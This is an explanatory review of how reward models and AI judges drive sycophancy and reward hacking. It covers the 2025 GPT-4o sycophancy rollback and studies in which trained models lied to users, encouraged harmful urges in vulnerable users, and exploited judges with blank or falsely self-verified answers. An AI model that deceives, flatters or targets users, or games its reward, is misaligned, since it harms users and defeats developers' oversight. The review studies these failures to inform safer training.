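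These studies used models from 2023, but the bias against hedging has persisted. All five reward models in *One Bias After Another* scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

### Stated confidence and calibration

A model can also state its confidence as a number. It is well calibrated if these numbers match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

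$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% and whose accuracy is 60% has an ECE of 30 percentage points.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line to answers from RewardBench giving a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Between two copies of an answer that differed only in this line, the reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse answer far more often.

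To see how the reward model's bias affects a policy, the team tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO in several ways. The table shows ECE in percentage points when the model answered without reasoning first. In the third column, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the bias could affect those scores directly. The last column uses the same prompts with a corrected reward model.

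| Test | Before tuning | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |

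Ordinary PPO improved this model's calibration on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsens calibration. This is probably because accuracy rose on those four tests and no training prompt asked for a confidence score that the reward model could inflate. When training prompts included such requests, calibration became worse than before tuning on five of the six tests, though only slightly on SciQ and CommonsenseQA.

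The confidence scores also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA before tuning, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% of the time, counting ties as half. After PPO with confidence requests, the figure was 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers corrected the reward model by training it further on copies of existing answers that expressed high or low confidence. They taught it to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one when raters had preferred the answer, and the reverse when raters had rejected it. This needs no new labels, but it treats preferred answers as correct, so it depends on raters having recognised the better answer.

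Tuning does not always raise stated confidence. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, confidence stayed at its original level under ordinary GRPO and rose only when they added a length penalty.

### Would better raters be fooled?

Raters with more time, better tools or more expertise should catch more errors. The official answers to the reading questions, after all, came from people without a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time or skill, so their results don't show how much more of either would help.

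Giving raters more time may not help if the reward model lacks the evidence they used. Wen and colleagues trained their specialised reward model on judgements that people had made without a time limit, yet tuning against it still made evaluators accept far more wrong answers. The raters could use evidence that the reward model never received, so it could learn only which arguments tended to go with a favourable verdict. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues, in which the reward model was given the passage, is the best evidence that access to the facts helps, though it did not test human raters.

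Tools help only if raters use them well. Hosking and colleagues told their error checkers to consult Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error, which gave them little reason to search carefully. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run the code, but the tuned model's programs often passed the tests the programmers chose. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators took dense answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, even when the references weren't credible. Errors of interpretation persisted even in a third round with a more analytical approach.

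Expert ratings are a less reliable guide when experts disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 for expert ratings of how well answers handled boundaries. A value this close to 0 means that differences between the answers explained very little of the variation in ratings. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

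Disagreement among raters, like any label noise, makes it easier for a reward model to learn a slight shared preference for polished or confident answers, though it doesn't mean the raters were fooled.

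## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on its users' ratings?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The rollout finished the next day, and users complained almost at once that the model flattered them. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation. OpenAI described more worrying replies in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

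Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### A new reward and a weaker brake

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI gave a fuller account of the training. It tunes its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, changed how the model used memories of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what that signal measured.

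OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. A made-up example shows how two changes can together make tuning increase sycophancy, even though tuning still reduces it with either change alone. In the example, the primary signal deducts 1 point from any answer that agrees with a user's mistake, and the base policy writes such answers 30% of the time. Under the e^{βr} rule with β = 4, tuning cuts the rate to about 1%. Adding a thumbs signal that gives these answers 0.8 points leaves them 0.2 points behind, and the tuned rate is 16%. Halving the weight of the primary signal, without the thumbs signal, leaves them 0.5 points behind, and the rate is 5%. Making both changes puts them 0.3 points ahead, and the rate is 59%, above the base policy's 30%.

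OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on its users' choices before April. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal, for *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day and that the model was trained on which one they chose. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them, so engineers kept using the choices in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

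### Why did the checks miss it?

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users and some high-stakes topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and they seemed to like it. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users were also more likely to come back every day. Experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it felt to use, and some thought it was slightly off.

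None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though its published model guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed good test results against a few testers' unease and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees told them the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had identified the problem before launch but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

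A larger A/B test would not have provided an independent check on answer quality. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of flattering answers and 50% of other answers. If training doubles the share of flattering answers from 30% to 60%, the overall thumbs-up rate rises from 53% to 56%. All of that gain comes from the extra flattery, and adding participants would only make the company more certain of it. Gao and colleagues could tell when their policies were getting worse because a separate gold model scored the answers. OpenAI's A/B test and its new reward both relied on users' approval, so a fault that users liked would improve both results.

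Test users had liked the updated model, but the public quickly objected to it. One possible reason is that a thumbs-up rates a single reply, and a compliment that pleases someone once may irritate them by the twentieth time. OpenAI hinted at this in its first statement, saying it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. However, people who complain online are not a random sample of users, and OpenAI has not published figures showing that the average user came to dislike the update.

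### How much did the ratings contribute?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It rolled back all the changes together, so the rollback cannot show which of them mattered. To test the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI could retrain the model without it, keep everything else the same and compare the results. It has not published such an ablation, and neither of its accounts gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that staff who examined the update found it had given too much weight to conversations users liked, but they give no measurements.

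The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include that one. OpenAI went back to it anyway to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. A signal that first entered training in April cannot explain sycophancy in March, but the older head-to-head choices might. So might supervised fine-tuning, which produced much of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found in small open models.

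The case therefore fits the theory of amplification well but does not establish how large a part the ratings played.

### An experiment with simulated users

There was already evidence from controlled experiments that training on user feedback can go badly wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need pairs. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations that these users rated especially high or low. The next round started from the newly trained model.

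The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
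| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

These results alone prove little about real users, because the researchers designed the simulated ones to reward bad answers. They concede that their set-up for risky actions is unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turns out pleasantly. But they also ran the therapy-style chats with a population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The rest rewarded good advice. The gameable users were described in ways that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while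 the other descriptions implied independence. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in the gameable 2% and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify the gameable users when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

The ratings from the 98% do not cancel out those from the 2%, because tuning changes the probabilities of answers separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed. Suppose an encouraging reply gains 1 point from a gameable user and loses 1 point from anyone else. Its average effect is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so a model that could not tell users apart would learn to avoid it. A model that can tell them apart scores highest by encouraging only the gameable users.

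Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer. But ChatGPT can remember facts about its users. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's accounts of what happened do not suggest that GPT-4o learned to single out vulnerable people.

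If a model did so, average ratings would barely change. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. That is about 560,000 people, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about seven of them. The estimate does not mean the chatbot caused these signs.

Standard tests also missed much of the harm in the simulated experiment. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues and a benchmark for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user in training was gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the trained therapy model's scores were no different from the original model's. So OpenAI might have missed some harms even with a sycophancy test, if the test had used general questions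 instead of conversations like those in training.

Adding examples from publicly available safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice in therapy-style chats. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the failed booking and instead tried to discourage the user, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

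The researchers also let a trained therapy model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, although they had never trained it on its reasoning. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answers.

### How do developers test for sycophancy now?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first scores, from an offline test on conversations resembling real traffic, in which a lower score is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. The April A/B test had recorded only what users liked and how much they used the model, but in early A/B tests of GPT-5, OpenAI also measured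 sycophancy directly by examining a random sample of the fast version's replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

The offline scores call for some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. The company does not say whether it used a different grader for the test results. If it used the same grader for both, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that this grader detects. The A/B figures come from real conversations, but any weakness in the grader would affect them too.

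User preferences still play a part in training. GPT-5 includes a router that selects which version of the model answers a question, and the router is continually trained on signals including how often users prefer a response. Commercial pressure also remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model was not connecting with people. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

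OpenAI has since tested for related problems. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI assessed every reply, not just the last, in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three topics. These tests cover behavior that overlaps with sycophancy but do not measure sycophancy directly, since a model can flatter a user's business plan without encouraging dependence.

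Anthropic began testing its Claude models for sycophancy in 2022. In its main test, one Claude model plays out a scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, another grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. It also released Petri, an open version of this testing tool, on which the 4.5 models did better than every other leading model Anthropic tried.

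The newer Claude models did worse on a harder test, in which Anthropic had them pick up partway through real conversations between users and older Claude models. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not specifically chosen conversations that had gone wrong, so it is hard to tell how many needed correcting. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, which users sometimes found excessive. Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5, which probably lowered its score.

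Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a much broader audit of about 3,200 simulated sessions per model. A judge model graded the sessions for several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Opus 5 did at least as well on sycophancy as three other recent Claude models. Anthropic presents these scores mainly as a way to compare models, because the judge grades every session for every quality, even those unlikely to come up.

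The same audit found Opus 5 slightly more condescending than the other three models. Anthropic had found a similar pattern in Sonnet 5, which was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to discouraging or moralising replies. The trade-off is not strict, since Opus 5 also scored higher for warmth than two of the three models it was compared with.

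## Which preferences do AI judges pass on to the models they grade?

Anthropic has a judge model grade its simulated conversations because there are too many for people to read. Training requires even more grading. A judge model scored about 128,000 answers in each run of the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta. At a minute per answer, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to score that many, and the main experiment had 41 runs.

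A reward model can score answers as quickly as a judge model, but developers must first collect preference pairs to train it, while a judge model needs only instructions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that this lets developers extend reinforcement learning to creative writing, healthcare and other open-ended tasks. Using a judge model also makes its preferences part of the reward.

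### Order, length and authorship

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews early research on several of these preferences. Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied position bias, in which a judge favours an answer because it comes first or second, and described self-preference, in which a judge favours its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) then found that judges could recognise their own answers, which may help explain why they prefer them. Other early work documented verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers.

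Position bias does the least harm in training, because position is not a property of the answer. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 30% of comparisons regardless of quality, and the developer randomises the order. An answer that would otherwise win 80% of the time then wins 71%. This weakens the training signal by shrinking the score gap from 1.4 to 0.9, but it gives no kind of answer an advantage that a policy could learn to exploit. Length and writing style are properties of the answer, so a policy can learn a judge's preferences about them.

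Recent judges show little position bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), five judge models from 2026 scored at most 6 on a measure of position bias, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. The newer judges gave padded answers lower scores, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded them. But emotional tone and appeals to authority influenced the newer judges as much as the older ones.

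The evidence on length is less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, but warns that it used only one rubric and one measure of length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models preferred longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five correctly chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that also read images were more vulnerable to verbosity bias than to position bias.

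Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model's own answer is often the better one. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) therefore used questions with known answers. The stronger models overestimated how often they beat other models, and the weaker ones underestimated it. The three largest models were the most accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell sharply when their own answer was wrong. This is a particular risk for systems such as DeepSeek-V4, where the policy grades its own answers.

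A judge may also favour models related to it. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every image-reading judge showed some self-preference, though GPT-4o showed little. Judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of the twelve possible pairings.

### Judging one's own students

Models can also become related through their training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one model writes a student model's training examples and the same model or a relative later judges the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train separate copies of the pre-trained models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teacher models then compared the students' answers on two public benchmarks.

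The preference leakage score measures how much higher a student model's win rate is when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two teachers' students. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%. If the students were equally good on average, that would mean a win rate of about 62% from a student's own teacher and 38% from the other.

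The score was also large for the pair of Llama and Gemini, at 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, but those two judges may still have favored a particular style. The score only measures how far two judges differ, so it does not show a preference they share.

Li and colleagues used Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, and varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote those answers.

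| Relation between judge and writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The bias remained almost intact after an extra generation of training. It also grew with the share of training data that the related model had written, and no threshold separated safe amounts from unsafe ones.

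Much of the effect comes from style. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. Yet the judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students. A small classifier trained to tell the students apart identified the right one of three 82% of the time, so the answers did contain detectable differences. A judge can evidently favour a familiar style without recognising where it comes from.

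In all these tests, the students imitated answers that a teacher had written. In preference tuning, a judge may only choose between answers, which seems to pass on much less. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of answers, then trained Mistral on the labels with DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%, which corresponds to win rates of roughly 53% and 47%. The figure comes from one pair of judges and one student model, and the team did not test whether stronger optimisation pressure would increase it.

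### What a reward model inherits

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has preferences before it sees any preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same group had earlier found that a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same data.

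The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The untuned language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

To test how long the difference lasts, the team trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma.

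One-word answers are very different from real conversations, and the team did not tune any policies against these reward models. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model's preferences do not come only from labels. When the labels contain little information about a choice, as is probably the case for love and freedom, the base model's preference can remain.

Reward models also tend to prefer their base model's writing. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models with the same base model ranked answers from that model, or a close relative, slightly higher than the other groups did. This preference remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

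Malik and colleagues found that a reward model unrelated to the policy can be less effective for tuning it. They used PPO to tune a Tülu 3 model against each of 17 reward models. The untuned policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Most of the reward models built from the Tülu line raised this average to about 60 when their training prompts matched those used in PPO. Reward models built from Llama Instruct did better on the reward-model benchmark, but the policies tuned with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Developers therefore have a practical reason to use a reward model related to the policy, even though it is likely to share some of the policy's preferences.

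### Style, facts and safety

Judges can also give the right criteria the wrong weights. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues asked judge models for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models they compared, the correlation between style and the overall verdict averaged 0.999 over four judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety.

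These correlations do not prove that style determined the verdict. A judge might have rated an answer's style highly because it favored the answer overall, and better models may write better in several ways at once. Feuer and colleagues therefore altered one model's answers and measured how much its score fell, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
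| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic answer can still be correct, so a penalty seven times larger than the one for a serious error is hard to defend. The 63% is less clear-cut because extreme compression may remove useful explanation.

The same study compared models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, the preference dataset labelled by GPT-4. A Llama 3 model first fine-tuned on the Magpie dataset rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. Its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9. Models first fine-tuned on two other datasets also scored higher on Arena-Hard and lower on world knowledge, but their safety scores hardly changed.

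Models tuned on GPT-4's preferences improved most on tests judged by a version of GPT-4. Some of that gain may reflect real improvements that the knowledge tests do not measure, such as clearer explanations. But given the results on preference leakage, some may also come from using versions of the same model both to label the training data and to judge the outcome. Almost all the comparisons used small models, and some other tuning methods did better than DPO.

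### When supportiveness becomes agreement

A developer can try to control these preferences by giving the judge a rubric, but the rubric can introduce its own bias. The details of the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how.

The researchers started with 3,602 values derived from a study of real conversations with AI. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each value by how likely a judge that overweighted it would be to make a model sycophantic. For the 200 highest-rated values, it predicted whether such a judge would choose the sycophantic or the appropriate reply in 20 test scenarios. From the 50 values with the strongest predicted effect, the researchers picked 20 that covered a range of themes, including empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony.

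Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics explicitly reward agreement. The supportiveness rubric rewards answers that "validate their views" and penalises those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A person can be supportive while correcting a mistake, so Claude Opus introduced the bias when it turned the value into a rubric.

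Each value also had a rubric that suppressed it, usually by asking for accuracy and honest correction. The team used GRPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B against each of the 40 rubrics, plus one with a neutral judge. Each copy wrote eight answers to every prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B scored each answer from 1 to 5. The team then tested the trained copies on about 3,300 messages, each containing a claim whose validity they had already labelled. A different grader, which did not see the training rubrics, flagged inappropriate agreement.

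After 1,000 steps, policies trained with rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for policies trained with rubrics that suppressed one and 37.89% for the neutral policy. Emphasising a value produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it for all 20 values. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points.

The average gap grew throughout training:

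| Training step | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap in agreement between the emphasised and suppressed rubrics grew at a roughly constant rate after the start and showed no sign of levelling off, so a longer run might have widened it further. About two thirds of the final gap came from the emphasised rubrics raising agreement above the neutral level, and the rest from the suppressed rubrics lowering it. Rubrics that often asked for agreement in plain words raised it by only two points compared with a neutral judge.

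The team had also chosen the 20 values for their likely effect. Among values picked at random, emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising clinical precision reduced it. Both results fit the wording of the rubrics, since the one for self-expression rewards making the user feel "understood and validated" and the one for clinical precision penalises reassuring generalities. The experiment does not show how often developers' own rubrics contain such a bias.

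Training a model to sound warmer can also make it agree with users more, even when no judge is involved. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content, then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

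Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. However, the researchers' definition of a warm style included validating language, so the training text may have taught some of the agreement directly, much as Meta's rubrics did.

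The effect is larger than Meta's, but the sizes are not comparable because the two studies used different models, tests and training methods. Together they suggest that a judge that rewards warmth could make a policy more sycophantic even if the judge's rubric doesn't mention agreement, though neither study tested this directly.

### Does AI feedback escape human bias?

AI judges have no egos, bad moods or need to finish quickly, so some people hope they will be fairer than human raters. Judges have improved. *Reliability without Validity* measured their agreement with reference verdicts on a set of hard comparisons, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.31, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. A current judge might therefore punish factual errors more than GPT-4o mini did in the study by Feuer and colleagues. Developers can also rewrite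 a rubric far more easily than they can retrain hundreds of raters.

Judge models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so they can pick up human preferences. Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, ranked eight leading models much as Chatbot Arena's human voters did, with a correlation of 0.81. Arena-Hard's rankings correlated less with two collections of tests with known answers, at 0.40 and 0.51. The human votes matched those tests better but still imperfectly, at 0.65 and 0.68. People and judges seem to share some preferences that have little to do with correctness.

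AI feedback can also be more biased than human feedback. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, for example, chose padded answers far more often than people did. Some of the newest judges give padded answers lower scores, but emotional tone still influences them.

Replacing many raters with one judge also removes some of the variety in preferences. If half the raters like a chatty style and half dislike it, their labels do little to make the policy chattier. A single judge that favors the style will reward it every time. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the choice of prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a change of emotional tone reversed a judge's verdict. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict, so a majority vote would have been wrong too.

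## Which blind spots of a judge does a model learn to exploit?

Some flaws in judge models are much cruder than a bias toward warm or familiar writing. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed even though the judge compared the policy's answers with reference solutions. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, typically just a phrase introducing reasoning that never followed, and the judge kept marking them correct.

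The researchers then gave ten near-empty answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them as correct 81% of the time, Qwen2.5 72B (the judge in the collapsed run) 67%, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. On one set of maths problems, however, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank answer 58% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (0.88 out of 1, corrected for chance), so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

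A judge can also have such a flaw without the policy exploiting it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with each of two judges: a small DeepSeek model, and a more accurate version of it that had been further trained to recognise correct answers. The original judge accepted lone symbols about 24% of the time in tests, but the policy trained with it did not exploit this. After about 450 iterations, the policy trained with the more accurate judge exploited its judge by submitting a single bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, and its real accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws.

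Some errors are harmless because they follow no pattern. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code while randomly reversing the test results for whole groups of answers. Reversing 20% of the groups changed the average score by at most one percentage point, and reversing 30% changed it by at most about two, although there were so few runs that the true losses could be larger. Reversing a group's results reverses the direction of its update, so at 20% the average update still points the right way, at roughly 60% of its normal strength. The experiment did not include errors that a judge makes consistently on a certain kind of answer, which a policy can learn to exploit.

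### How often does a flaw earn a reward?

Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. Before training, they measure how often the starting policy writes each kind of bad answer, or pattern, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They then calculate the pattern's exposure:

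$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of answers in each training step, 256 in the experiments. p̂ is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards per step for the pattern when training begins.

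One of their runs shows how the flaw that a judge accepts most often can lose to a more frequent one. In 2.13% of its answers, the starting policy claimed that some advanced method had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. In 0.59% of its answers, the policy asserted that the answer was correct and could be proved, without proving it. The judge accepted this 90% of the time. The exposures are

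$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

The claim about an advanced method initially received more than twice as many rewards per step as the other pattern. It spread first, starting at step 60, and the other pattern never became common.

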